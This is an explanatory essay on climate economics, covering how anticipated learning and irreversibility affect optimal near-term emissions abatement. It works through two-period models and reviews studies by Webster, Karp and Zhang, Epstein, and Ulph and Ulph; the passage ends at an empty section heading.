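# Why anticipated learning about climate barely changes optimal near-term abatement, and whether the same holds for AI

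## The choice between cutting emissions now and waiting to learn

In the economics of climate change, anticipated learning is a planner's expectation, when first deciding about emissions, that uncertainty will shrink before a later decision. The idea comes from a long policy dispute. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now, while most of the harm it prevents is decades away and of unknown size. Some people have therefore argued for waiting until research gives a better answer, while others have pointed out that the gases build up in the meantime. In the 1990s economists began to model the dispute mathematically, and several got a result that supported neither side. The best amount of abatement today, meaning the cut in emissions below what they would be without any policy, was almost the same whether or not the planner expected to learn.

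### A slow pollutant and two unknowns

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, so its harm depends on how much has accumulated in the air, not on the current year's emissions. *The Economics of Climate Policy* (Kolstad and Toman, 2001) puts the lifetime of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at decades to hundreds of years, depending on the gas. Changing a single year's emissions therefore has a trivial effect on concentrations, and even large cuts take decades to affect them noticeably.

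The stock of greenhouse gases changes slowly, which supports arguments both for waiting and for acting now. A government that waits a few years adds little to the stock, but if it then gets bad news, it cannot reduce the stock quickly. An article on openDemocracy rejected wait-and-see policies for this reason, arguing that they suit systems where a problem can be corrected soon after it is spotted, whereas the climate has long delays at every stage.

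How much warming a given stock produces depends on climate sensitivity, the rise in average global temperature that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Around 1990 the usual range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Michael Schlesinger of the University of Illinois and his colleague Xingjian Jiang had made projections with both values for the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They recalled in *Revised projection of future greenhouse warming* (1991) that, under the highest of four emissions scenarios, the world would warm between 1990 and 2100 by 2.31 °C with the low value and 5.15 °C with the high one.

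Scientists could not tell from measurements which value was right, because the oceans absorb heat and delay warming, and sulphate particles from burning fuel cool the air and mask part of the warming. The modest temperature rise of the twentieth century was consistent with either a low sensitivity or a high one whose effects had yet to appear. Climate models also disagreed, largely over how clouds respond to warming.

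The other unknown is the damage function, which converts a temperature into an economic loss. Many studies use a version by the economist William Nordhaus:

d = η × (ΔT)^π

Here d is the share of world output lost in a year, ΔT is the temperature rise since preindustrial times, η sets the overall severity of losses, and the exponent π sets how steeply they climb as the world warms. *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000) takes its values of η from a survey of expert opinion, and the high value is eight times the low one.

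Kolstad and Toman's review makes that spread plausible. Economists could put rough figures on lost harvests and other market goods, at least in rich countries, but money values for human health or ecosystems were seriously debated, and there was very little evidence for poor countries. Even for sea-level rise, perhaps the best understood physical effect, the scenarios for 2100 ranged from under 20 centimetres to almost 100. Damage also depends on how fast the change comes. If the sea flooded Manhattan over a millennium or two, New York could move inland, but a rapid flood would be enormously costly even if the city ended up at the same inland site.

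To compare policies, economists combine these pieces in an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links an economy to a simplified climate.

### The 1991 exchange in *Eos*

In April 1990, Schlesinger attended a White House conference on global change, where he heard two opposing policy positions. Neither seemed to him to be based on a scientific evaluation, so he and Jiang calculated how much warming a delay would add. They modeled a 20-year transition from the IPCC's "business-as-usual" scenario to one of the lower-emission scenarios, then modeled the same transition starting ten years later. The later start made only a small difference to the temperature in 2100 at every climate sensitivity they tried.

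Risbey, Handel and Stone challenged Schlesinger and Jiang's conclusion in "Should We Delay Responses to the Greenhouse Issue?", published in the American Geophysical Union's *Eos*. Schlesinger and Jiang replied in *A Phased-in approach to greenhouse-gas-induced climatic change* (1991), supporting their claim with an estimate that a ten-year deferral would lose at most 5 percent of the potential reduction in warming. They concluded that the issue was less urgent than some had thought and that there was some time to improve understanding first. Risbey and his co-authors responded with "Do We Know What Difference a Delay Makes?"

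The 5 percent is the share of avoidable warming that the delay would fail to prevent. Earlier that year, *Keep Cool* (1991), in the magazine Reason, had given it as a 5 percent increase in 2100 temperatures, which is a different quantity. In the IPCC projections with high climate sensitivity, going from the highest scenario to the lowest avoids about 3.5 °C of warming. Losing 5 percent of that adds roughly 0.18 °C to the 1.61 °C of warming that still occurs in the lowest scenario, an increase of about 11 percent. This is small in degrees, but it assumes a single ten-year delay followed by a transition that actually happens, and the calculation leaves out abatement costs, monetary damages and learning. Even if a delay does little harm, the case for waiting also depends on what would be gained by it.

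Webster and Jacoby (2000), in *Should we wait for more data?*, called the exchange a good example of the choice between acting now and waiting. The debate had changed little in the nine years since. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty and Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2000), Webster described a deadlock between people who wanted to delay any response until more was known and people who thought there was no time to wait because climate change is irreversible. According to Webster and Jacoby, the case for waiting rests on the unstated premise that the ability to learn later necessarily calls for weaker near-term policy, which can be checked with a model.

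### Two planners with the same beliefs

Checking whether expected learning changes near-term abatement requires only two decisions. The first covers emissions over the next few years, before any new information arrives. The second covers the rest of the horizon and comes later, after ten years in Webster, Jakobovits and Norton's *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy* (2008). They use this layout because only today's decision has to be made today, and governments can revise the later ones.

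Suppose two planners each decide how much to cut emissions now and then decide again later. One knows from the start that she will learn exactly how harmful warming is before her second decision, while the other knows she will still be just as unsure. The learning effect is the difference between their first decisions. Their second decisions will usually differ, because only one planner will have new information to respond to, but that difference is not part of the learning effect.

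Both planners hold the same beliefs today. For example, both might put the chance of severe damage at one in five. The planner who expects to learn has no extra information when she makes her first choice, and expecting to learn does not mean expecting good news. The two are easy to confuse in public argument because people who say "let's wait for the science" often also suspect that the science will be reassuring. That suspicion is a belief about damages, and it would justify less abatement even if no further research ever came in.

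The economist solves the problem backwards. She first finds the best second-period choice for each amount of emissions the first period might leave behind. That choice can be tailored to the severity of damage if the severity has been learned by then, but otherwise a single choice has to serve every possible severity. Given these second-period choices, she then finds the first-period emissions level with the lowest expected cost over both periods. The first choice has to average over all the possible severities even when learning is expected later.

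Webster treats the difference between the first-period choices under complete learning and under no learning as the largest effect that learning could have, because these are the two extremes. O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006), in *Learning and climate change*, define learning as new information that changes our assessment of uncertainty. This includes findings that increase uncertainty, and they also note work on how learning could lead people away from the truth. The two-period comparison excludes both cases because it assumes that people learn either everything or nothing.

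It also usually assumes passive learning, which comes with time whatever anyone does, rather than active learning, which depends on the decisions taken. A government might learn actively by paying for research, for example, or by observing how fast the climate responds to its own emissions. Webster, who calls passive learning "autonomous", left active learning and the purchase of information for later work. Excluding them simplifies the comparison, because if today's emissions or abatement also produced information, the planner would have another reason to change them.

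### What information is worth and what it changes today

When people discuss uncertainty, they often confuse the effect of anticipated learning with the effect of uncertainty itself. Suppose climate sensitivity is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 °C, and damage grows with the square of warming. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, a planner who uses the average warming, 3 °C, gets a damage score of 9. A planner who averages the damages gets 11.25, a quarter more, which is a reason to abate more even if neither planner ever learns anything. According to *Sequential climate change policy*, early two-decision studies suggested that greater uncertainty favoured stronger immediate action while the prospect of learning favoured weaker action, and later work qualified both findings.

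The other question is how much information is worth, meaning the expected gain from being able to adjust later decisions to what one has learned. A government can use this value to decide which research to fund. Nordhaus calculated it for climate change, and he and David Popp calculated how the value of perfect information depends on when it arrives.

Webster points out that several well-known studies address questions close to the learning effect but do not measure it. In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (1992), Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger looked for the best policy when governments will revise it as the science improves, but did not compare it with the best policy for a planner who learns nothing. Alan Manne and Richard Richels compared a planner who will learn later with one who is certain from the outset. These planners differ in what they know today, so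 the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expecting to learn.

Information can be very valuable without changing the best choice today. In an invented example, each tonne of emissions does either $20 or $60 of harm, with equal odds, regardless of when it is emitted. In each of two periods, the cost of cutting one more tonne starts at zero and rises by $1 with every million tonnes cut. A planner who will never learn the true harm uses the average of $40 and cuts 40 million tonnes in each period. A planner who expects to learn it before the second period also cuts 40 million tonnes in the first, because she still knows only the odds and her cuts now don't affect the costs or benefits of later cuts. In the second period, she cuts 20 million tonnes if the harm is $20 and 60 million if it is $60.

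The second period's net benefit, which is the avoided harm minus the cost of abatement, is $800 million without the information and averages $1 billion with it. The information is therefore worth $200 million, but the learning effect is zero.

In this example, anticipated learning has exactly zero effect on abatement today because neither period's choice affects the other. If abatement today made later abatement cheaper, or if a larger stock made each further tonne more harmful, the planner would have to consider now what she might want to do later, and expecting to learn could change her first choice. The size and direction of that change depend on the model.

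The size of today's cut is a separate question from whether expected learning changes it. Both planners in the example would cut 400 million tonnes today if the harm were ten times larger and 4 million if it were a tenth as large, and the learning effect would be zero in either case. In Webster's main results, both planners chose no controls, but that followed from the costs and damages he assumed. Someone who assumed higher damages could find that both planners choose the same steep cut. Webster thought the dispute over acting now or waiting was really about expected costs and damages, and that learning was a distraction.

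In 2006, O'Neill and 16 coauthors reviewed the question in a five-page comment and reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emissions reductions. One of the coauthors, Schlesinger, had concluded in 1991 that there was time to spare. The consensus removes one argument for delay, but it does not show how much to abate. A government that expected low damages and high costs could accept it and still do little.

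There are near-term options besides abatement. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) thought that institutional reform, technical aid to developing countries and research on emission-reducing technologies were more important for the time being than targets and timetables. The two-period models include only the choice of emissions, not these other measures.

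Three studies provide much of the argument about why the learning effect is so small. Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that it is small partly because greenhouse gases decay slowly, so a few years' emissions hardly change the total. In 1997, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph examined whether the inability to take emissions back matters to a planner who expects to learn, and found a slight effect toward less abatement. Webster disputed the earlier explanations in 2000 and argued that the learning effect is small because today's decision barely changes the marginal costs of tomorrow's.

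## The freedom to correct later, which lowers abatement today

A planner who expects to learn how harmful warming is can cut emissions harder later if warming proves more harmful than expected. The carbon dioxide remaining from today's emissions will then do less damage, because less new carbon dioxide will join it. On average this makes emitting today a little less harmful, so the best cut today is smaller. The effect does not depend on irreversibility, so it appears even when the planner can remove carbon dioxide from the air.

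### A two-period example

Suppose a country gains 10e − ½e² from emitting e units of carbon dioxide in a period. The first unit is worth almost 10, each further unit is worth less, and the total gain peaks at 10 units. Without a climate policy the country therefore emits 10 units, and its abatement is 10 − e.

Emissions from both periods stay in the air and do damage in the second period:

damage = ½θ(e₁ + e₂)²

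Here e₁ and e₂ are emissions in the first and second periods, and θ is the severity of damage, which is 0.5 or 2.5 with equal odds. The planner counts second-period gains and losses at half their value (a discount factor of 0.5). She can also remove carbon in the second period, which makes e₂ negative. The benefit formula then gives the cost of removal.

She solves the problem backwards. In the second period e₁ is already fixed, and she emits until the benefit of one more unit, 10 − e₂, equals the damage it does, θ(e₁ + e₂). This gives

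e₂ = (10 − θe₁) / (1 + θ)

The total stock is then (10 + e₁) / (1 + θ), and one more unit of stock does damage of

θ(10 + e₁) / (1 + θ)

That is also the later cost of emitting one more unit today. The extra unit would make her change e₂ slightly, but she has already set e₂ where a small change gains as much as it loses, so only the direct damage counts. In the first period she emits until the benefit of the last unit equals half the expected later cost:

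10 − e₁ = 0.5 × (10 + e₁) × (expected value of θ / (1 + θ))

A planner who will never learn θ has to pick one e₂ for both cases. Damage is proportional to θ, so she uses the average, 1.5, and the last bracket is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. Her best first-period emissions are 5.38. A planner who will learn θ can pick a different e₂ in each case, so the bracket becomes the average of 0.5 / 1.5 and 2.5 / 3.5, which is 0.524. Her best first-period emissions are 5.85. Expecting to learn therefore lowers first-period abatement by 10 percent, from 4.62 to 4.15.

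The difference arises because learning lowers the average damage done by the last unit of the stock. If both planners emit 5.38 in the first period, the one who never learns then emits 0.77, leaving a stock of 6.15. The last unit of that stock does damage of 3.08 if θ is low and 15.38 if it is high, an average of 9.23. The planner who learns lets the stock rise to 10.26 if θ is low and holds it to 4.40 if θ is high. The last unit then does damage of 5.13 or 10.99, an average of 8.06.

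After good news the planner emits more, which makes the carbon left over from today more harmful at the margin than it would have been without learning, and after bad news she emits less, which makes it less harmful. The reduction in harm is more than twice as large as the increase, because each unit she avoids in the severe case would have done five times as much damage as a unit she adds in the mild one.

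The planner who learns raises her first-period emissions to 5.85. She then emits 4.72 in the mild case and removes 1.32 in the severe case, so the result depends on removal being possible.

The size of the effect depends on how much there is to learn. The average severity is 1.5 in every row below, so a planner who never learns always abates 4.62.

| Possible values of θ | Abatement with learning | Reduction due to learning |
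|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 3.16 | 32% |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 4.15 | 10% |
| 1 and 2 | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 1.25 and 1.75 | 4.59 | 0.5% |

If the two values are 1.5 − d and 1.5 + d, the expected value of θ / (1 + θ) is 1 − 2.5 / (6.25 − d²), which approaches the no-learning figure of 0.6 as d shrinks to zero. Once the values are fairly close, halving the gap between them cuts the effect of learning to about a quarter. The effect is small for similar values because a planner who has to choose one compromise for both is not far wrong in either case.

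### Why the ability to adapt is not enough

Learning does not always lower abatement, even though a planner who can adapt is better off whatever the news. Her first decision depends on the damage from one more unit of emissions, which may not fall even when she is better off overall.

The learning effect is zero if the damage formula is changed to θS + ½S², where S is the total stock and θ is 0 or 4 with equal odds. The planner is now unsure how harmful each unit is, but she knows exactly how fast the harm per unit grows as the stock rises. If she learns θ, she emits one unit more in the mild case than she would have without learning, and one unit less in the severe case. Marginal damage rises by 1 in the mild case and falls by 1 in the severe case, so its average does not change. She therefore emits 5.6 in the first period whether or not she expects to learn, even though the stock still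 links the two periods.

In the original example the planner was unsure about the slope of marginal damage. The fraction θ / (1 + θ) rises with θ but flattens out, so its average over several values of θ is lower than its value at the average θ. This result, called Jensen's inequality, produces the whole learning effect in the example and is also the basis of the best-known general proof that learning lowers abatement.

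### The proof for many rounds of learning

That proof is by two economists, Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*. Their regulator chooses emissions in every period without end, and news about damages may arrive never, a few times or in every period. As in the example, the benefit of emissions is quadratic. Damage in each period is

damage = ½G(S − S̄)²ω

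where S is the stock of carbon, S̄ is the level at which it does no harm, and G is the unknown slope of marginal damage, which plays the part of θ. The last term, ω, is a random shock that averages 1. The regulator observes the damage and the stock but not the shock, so a costly decade may mean that G is high or only that the decade was unlucky. She revises her estimate of G after each period and never becomes entirely certain.

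Learning is passive here, meaning that the regulator cannot get a clearer signal by letting more carbon build up, because dividing the damage by ½(S − S̄)² gives Gω whatever the size of the stock.

The proof works with the value of the whole problem from a given stock onwards, which always has the form

value = λ + μS + ½ρS²

The coefficients λ, μ and ρ depend on the regulator's beliefs and on how many rounds of learning lie ahead, and ρ is always negative. One more unit of stock costs her −μ − ρS over the entire future, which economists call the shadow cost. She emits until the marginal benefit of emissions equals the discounted shadow cost she expects next period, which is the many-period version of the rule in the example.

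With no learning ahead, ρ has an exact formula and falls as the expected value of G rises, steeply at first and then more gently. One round of news may move the regulator's estimate of G up or down, but on average the new estimate will equal today's, since otherwise she would already have revised it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ρ over the possible new estimates is higher (closer to zero) than ρ at today's estimate. One round of learning therefore makes the shadow cost rise less steeply with the stock.

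Karp and Zhang then show by induction that each further round raises ρ again. More information makes the regulator better off at every possible stock, so the value curve with more learning lies above the other curve everywhere. Its ρ cannot be lower, because a quadratic curve with a lower ρ would fall below the other at very large stocks. The coefficient μ needs a separate argument, but with this damage formula it rises too. The shadow cost is therefore lower at every stock, and current emissions are higher.

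The theorem compares regulators who hold the same beliefs. It does not mean that a regulator who learns will always abate less. If she underestimates G at first and eventually discovers the truth, she ends up abating more than one who never learns.

Karp and Zhang compare the effect of learning to that of greater optimism about damages, and suggest that this simple intuition should hold for other functional forms. The example with the known slope is a reason for caution about that, and they stress that uncertainty about the slope is the critical feature of their model. In a later review, *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, Lange and Treich (2008) warn against using learning as a general argument for higher or lower emissions without studying the specific costs and benefits over time.

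### Two versions and two sizes

The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, so Karp and Zhang fitted the model to the climate to estimate its size. Each period lasts ten years and the discount rate is 3 percent a year. The atmosphere starts with 781 billion tonnes of carbon, against 590 billion before industrialisation, and half of any excess over the pre-industrial level disappears in 83 years. Without policy, emissions add 116.73 billion tonnes to the atmosphere each decade, which takes the stock to 1,500 billion in 2100. The abatement costs approximate a formula from Nordhaus.

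They based damages on Nordhaus's survey of experts, whose estimates of the annual loss from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 0 to 21 percent of world output, with a mean of 3.6 percent. They assumed that half of the uncertainty, measured by the variance of the logarithm of damages, was about G and could be reduced by learning, while the other half came from random shocks. They then compared first-decade abatement when learning continues indefinitely with what a regulator who never learns would choose. Learning lowered abatement by an amount they called significant: 16 percent when the initial estimate of the loss from a doubling was 0.3 percent of output, 19 percent when it was 1.33 percent, and 20 percent when it was 3.6 percent.

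Five years earlier, Karp and Zhang (2001) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a working paper, *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. They reported that the best level of emissions was not sensitive to learning about damages. Starting from an estimated loss of 1.33 percent, the regulator cut first-decade emissions by 9.8 percent without learning and 9.6 percent with passive learning. Passive learning lowered the carbon tax needed for the cut from $22.03 to $21.50 per tonne of carbon. Karp and Zhang thought the hope of better science might be a "red herring" in the debate over current policy.

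The economic assumptions do not explain the change. Both versions have the same discount factor, abatement costs, initial stock, decay rate and degree of uncertainty. The working paper's damage formula lacks the factor of ½, but its damage parameter is half as large, so the damages are identical. Abatement cost shocks persist from decade to decade in the working paper and are independent in the later version, but Karp and Zhang had shown in 2001 that this persistence does not affect optimal emissions under passive learning when the expected shock is zero. The working paper also covers active learning, which requires a more complicated numerical method, and it does not prove that learning lowers abatement. For passive learning, though, the regulator faces the same problem in both versions, and Karp and Zhang solved it with the same type of numerical approximation.

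The two papers also agree on the results without learning. The 2006 article reports that raising the estimated loss from 1.33 to 3.6 percent increases abatement by 138 percent, and the working paper's abatement figures for the same two cases, 9.8 and 23.4 percent, imply the same increase. The disagreement must therefore come from the calculation with learning.

The formulas in the 2006 appendix can be used to check how large that effect could be. With the published parameters, and counting only the carbon above the pre-industrial level, they give abatement of 9.8 percent without learning, as in 2001. If the regulator will learn G exactly after the first decade, they give 9.4 percent, which is about 4 percent lower. No other pattern of passive learning in the model could lower today's abatement more, because every other pattern gives her less information or gives it later. With an estimated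 loss of 3.6 percent of output, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent in the article.

The working paper's 9.6 percent is between the limits of 9.8 and 9.4, whereas a 19 percent reduction would lower abatement to about 8 percent. The article does not cite the working paper or explain the difference. The later numerical solution may contain an error, or the published parameters may not be the ones used. Either way, the proof that learning lowers abatement is unaffected, but for this calibration a reduction of a few percent is much more credible than one of 15 to 20 percent.

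### Why the climate figure is below the example's

Learning has less effect in the climate calibration than in the two-period example, even though the experts disagreed widely about damages, because marginal damage rises much more slowly than marginal abatement cost. For each extra billion tonnes the regulator cuts in a decade, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $1.92. For each extra billion tonnes in the air, the damage from one more tonne rises by about 2 cents in that decade, or about 6 cents counting all the later decades. In the two-period example, marginal damage rose one and a half times as fast as marginal abatement cost.

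Dividing both values of θ in the example by 100 similarly shrinks the learning effect, from 10 percent of abatement to 0.6 percent, even though the severe case is still five times as bad as the mild one. When θ is that small, θ / (1 + θ) is almost a straight line, so Jensen's inequality has little effect. The planner changes her second-period emissions so little in response to the news that the damage done by today's leftover carbon hardly changes either.

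The initial estimate of damages affects near-term abatement far more than anticipated learning does. In the 2001 calculations, raising the expected loss from 1.33 to 1.83 percent of output increased first-decade abatement from 9.8 to 13.1 percent, many times the change from expecting to learn.

### How much correction the model needs

A regulator who abates less today because she can correct later has to be able to correct in time. Karp and Zhang tested this by giving her an initial loss estimate of 1.33 percent when the true loss was 3.6 percent. At first she emits more than a regulator with the same estimate who never learns, and more than one who knows the truth. But within five decades the expected stock is very close to its path under a fully informed regulator. In the working paper, her estimate took about 50 years to cover 80 percent of the distance to the truth and 210 years to cover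 95 percent. The stock also changes slowly, so she has time to learn before it moves far from the informed path.

This assumes that damages rise smoothly, with no unknown threshold beyond which they become catastrophic, and that governments act on what they learn. Karp and Zhang acknowledged in 2001 that their reassuring finding might be true but irrelevant if there was no political will to base abatement on current science. A lack of political will would also remove the planner's reason to emit more now, because if bad news doesn't lead to deeper cuts, today's carbon will do as much harm as it would without the news.

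With these climate figures, at least, the regulator can correct later without removing carbon. The model allows negative emissions, but Karp and Zhang found that she would want them only if she came to believe that doubling carbon dioxide would reduce world output by more than 61 percent. They ran 1,000 simulations of 500 years each, in which her estimate of this loss started at 1.33 percent and the true loss was 42 percent, twice the most pessimistic expert's figure. Her estimate never rose high enough for her to stop emissions altogether.

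## Emissions that cannot be taken back

In the two-period example, a planner who learns that damage is severe removes 1.32 units of carbon from the air. If removal is impossible, the most she can do is stop emitting, which leaves more carbon in the air than she wants. She can foresee this, so she has a reason to emit less in the first period. Economists call this the irreversibility effect and knew about it long before they applied it to the climate.

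### The dam and the valley

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered development that permanently destroys a natural area, and concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict it to some extent.

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. A dam built now brings a gain of 1 over the first ten years. After that, the dam will be worth either 6 more than the wild valley or 4 less, with equal odds, so its expected later gain is also 1. If the government will never learn which, it should build now, because building now is worth 2 and building later is worth 1. If it will learn in ten years, it should wait and build only if the dam turns out to be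 worth more than the valley. Waiting is then worth half of 6, or 3, which is more than the 2 from building now, even though the government gives up the first decade's gain.

The prospect of information raised the value of waiting from 1 to 3, an increase economists call quasi-option value. It added nothing to the value of building now, because a government that has already flooded the valley can't act on what it learns. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, used this reasoning to prove that for any all-or-nothing choice, if keeping the options open is the better decision without the prospect of information, it is still the better decision with it.

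Emissions can be cut by any amount, and the harm from each tonne depends on how many others are in the air. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), Arrow, Fisher and Henry had established their result only for all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. Economists nevertheless applied it to greenhouse gases. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes a wish to "under-emit" today to avoid irreversible environmental harm, and an opposing wish to avoid sinking money into equipment that may prove unnecessary.

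### Epstein's test

Epstein also analysed the case where the first choice can be of any size. He called one source of information more informative than another if every possible user would be at least as well off with the first as with the second. A more informative source spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart, while their average stays at what she believes today. By Jensen's inequality, this wider spread raises the average of any convex function of those beliefs (one whose graph bends upwards) and lowers the average of any concave function (one whose graph bends downwards).

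Epstein applied this to the marginal future value of the first action, which is how much one more unit of it now adds to the later payoff, given that the planner will adjust her second decision to what she learns. Better information raises the average of that value if it is convex in her beliefs, so she should do more of the first action, and lowers it if it is concave, so she should do less.

For emissions, the marginal future cost is easier to use, and it reverses the directions. Learning raises today's emissions if this cost is concave in beliefs and lowers them if it is convex. If it is neither, Epstein showed that learning can raise or lower emissions, depending on the kind of information that arrives.

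In one of his models, the test supports the irreversibility effect. A planner with a fixed area of farmland can pave some of it for highways now and more later, but cannot turn highways back into farms. Leaving one more acre unpaved has no later value if the news makes her want to pave it anyway. If the news makes her wish she had more farmland, the acre is worth the difference between its value as a farm and as a road, which rises in a straight line with her beliefs. The graph of the acre's later value against her beliefs is therefore convex, since it is flat and then slopes upwards. As a result, better information makes her leave more farmland unpaved.

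Information affects the planner's first decision only if the constraint binds after some messages and not after others. Suppose two possible messages would both leave her wanting more farmland than she has, so that the constraint binds after either one. Merging them into one vaguer message would not change what she does today, because both fall on the same side of the bend, where the graph is a straight line. The same is true of two messages that would both make her pave more.

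Irreversibility alone does not guarantee the result, as Epstein found with a model of saving. A person cannot get back money she spends today, which gives her a reason to save more if she will soon learn the return on her investments. But the information will also make her better off later, which gives her a reason to save less. Expecting the information leads her to save more if her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer, is below 1, and to save less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, it does not affect her saving.

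### Why the climate fails both halves of the test

Highways and farms are a simple case because the first decision affects the later payoff only by limiting the second decision. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, shows that when the two payoffs are otherwise separate and there is no such limit, the first decision doesn't depend on future information. But today's emissions also do damage later, so they affect the later payoff even when they don't limit the second decision.

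In the two-period example, let m be the severity of damage that the planner expects after hearing the news. If she learns θ exactly, m is equal to θ, and if she learns nothing, it stays at the average. Her best second-period emissions are (10 − me₁) / (1 + m), which is positive only while m is below 10/e₁. Beyond that point she would like to remove carbon, and if she can't, she emits nothing. The later cost of emitting one more unit today is therefore

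m(e₁ + 10) / (1 + m) while m is below 10/e₁

me₁ once m is above 10/e₁

The first expression is concave in m, because worse news leads the planner to cut later emissions, which limits the harm from today's emissions. The second is a straight line, because she has no emissions left to cut. The slope jumps up where they meet, at m = 10/e₁, which makes the curve convex at that point. If she emitted 5.38 units in the first period, the kink would be at m = 1.86, and the slope would rise there from about 1.9 to 5.4.

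The whole curve is therefore neither concave nor convex, and Epstein's test is inconclusive. The model in which Karp and Zhang proved that learning lowers abatement has only the concave part, because their regulator can remove carbon. De Lara explains that the test often fails because it depends on the difference between two functions that are each convex in beliefs, and there is usually no reason for such a difference to be convex.

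### When learning raises emissions and when it lowers them

The sign of the learning effect depends on where the possible values of θ lie relative to the kink. The table gives first-period emissions for four pairs of equally likely values. In every row, a planner who will never learn makes the same choice whether or not removal is possible, because she never wants to use it.

| Possible values of θ | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, removal impossible |
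|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 7.14 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| 0 and 2 | 6.00 | 7.14 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 5.38 | 5.85 | 5.37 |
| 1 and 3 | 5.00 | 5.24 | 4.67 |

When θ is 0 or 1, learning raises emissions from 7.14 to 7.78, which lowers abatement by 22 percent. Even after bad news, the planner wants to emit 1.11 units in the second period, so the ban on removal does not bind.

When θ is 1 or 3, learning lowers first-period emissions from 5.00 to 4.67 units, which raises abatement by 7 percent. If she could remove emissions later, she would emit 5.24 units in the first period and remove 1.43 after bad news. Because she can't, she emits less at the start.

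With the pair 0.5 and 2.5, learning barely changes first-period emissions, because being able to correct later raises them by 0.46 and being unable to remove past emissions lowers them by 0.48. Without learning, she would emit 5.38 units. The expected later cost of the last of those units is 9.23 without learning and 9.29 with it.

These two large effects cancel only because of the numbers in the example. If both values of θ are half a unit lower, at 0 and 2, learning raises emissions from 6.00 to 6.67 even though the constraint binds after bad news. If both are half a unit higher, learning lowers emissions. A reader who sees only a near-zero learning effect therefore cannot tell whether two strong forces happen to cancel or neither force is strong.

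In De Lara's description, a planner who expects to learn maximises the same payoff as one who doesn't, plus the value of the information, which depends on her first decision. Expecting to learn therefore shifts that decision towards the level of emissions at which the information is most valuable. With θ at 0.5 or 2.5 and no removal, that level is 5.31, very close to the 5.38 she would choose without learning. The information becomes more valuable as first-period emissions rise to 5.31, because extra carbon in the air makes it more important to know how harmful carbon is. Beyond that level, bad news becomes less useful because she would emit little in the second period anyway. At 5.38 the information is worth about 4.1, or a seventh of her expected payoff without learning, but expecting it gives her almost no reason to change her first decision.

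How much she expects to learn can also determine whether she raises or lowers first-period emissions. If research will not reveal θ but will move the probability of the severe case from 50 percent to either 35 or 65 percent, her expected severity will become 1.2 or 1.8. Both values are below the kink, so only the concave part of the curve matters, and she raises first-period emissions to 5.42. With complete learning, she lowers them to 5.37. Partial learning thus has nearly twice the effect of complete learning, in the opposite direction. Webster's assumption that comparing complete learning with no learning shows the largest possible effect is therefore unsafe when emissions are irreversible.

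### What Ulph and Ulph found

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) responded to economists who had read the work on irreversibility as a case for more abatement now. It showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether expected learning raises or lowers emissions. It then derived another sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect to hold.

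In the quadratic example, learning cannot raise first-period emissions if a planner who will never learn would emit nothing in the second period. This condition is sufficient because of the shape of the cost curve. The later cost of one more unit is higher than me₁ below the kink and equal to it above, so the curve never falls below the straight line me₁. When the planner without learning would emit nothing in the second period, her average belief puts her on that line. If she learns instead, each possible piece of news puts her on the line or above it, so the average later cost cannot fall. The row with θ at 1 and 3 just meets the condition, because the planner without learning chooses second-period emissions of exactly zero.

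The condition is demanding because current beliefs must already justify stopping all emissions in the second period. It is sufficient but not necessary. When θ is 0.5 or 2.5, for example, the planner without learning still emits 0.77 units in the second period, yet complete information slightly lowers her first-period emissions.

Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model that David Maddison published in 1994. A working paper with the same title as their article reports that anticipated learning lowered current abatement for most parameter values. Karp and Zhang describe the effect in these calculations as usually small. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, add that the sufficient condition from the two-period theory no longer held when Ulph and Ulph simulated many periods, and that emissions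 were higher with learning than without.

A longer horizon probably makes the constraint less important. In a two-period model, a planner who gets bad news has only one chance to respond and may cut emissions to zero at once. With many periods, she can cut further each decade, and a limit she might reach only in the distant future affects her decisions today less. "Most parameter values" refers to the combinations that Ulph and Ulph tried, so it is not a probability that learning lowers abatement in the real world.

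Times Higher Education reported the finding in a much stronger form, saying that, according to the Ulphs' research, cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging and increasing them might even be beneficial. It quoted Alistair Ulph on the political danger of high fuel prices and on his expectation that preventive measures would be cheaper in future than people thought. Both may be reasons to abate less now, but they would apply whether or not anyone expected to learn more about damages.

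The result also assumes a single planner for the whole world. *Who Gains from Learning about Global Warming?* (Ulph and Ulph, 1996) models separate national governments that respond to one another. This rivalry can make countries cut emissions sooner in cases where a single planner would delay cuts because of the prospect of learning. Better information always benefits a single planner, but it can leave countries worse off, for instance if they learn that damages are much higher than expected in some of them and much lower in others. A model with one planner may therefore get the direction of learning's effect on near-term cuts wrong for governments that do not cooperate.

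### Whether the constraint binds

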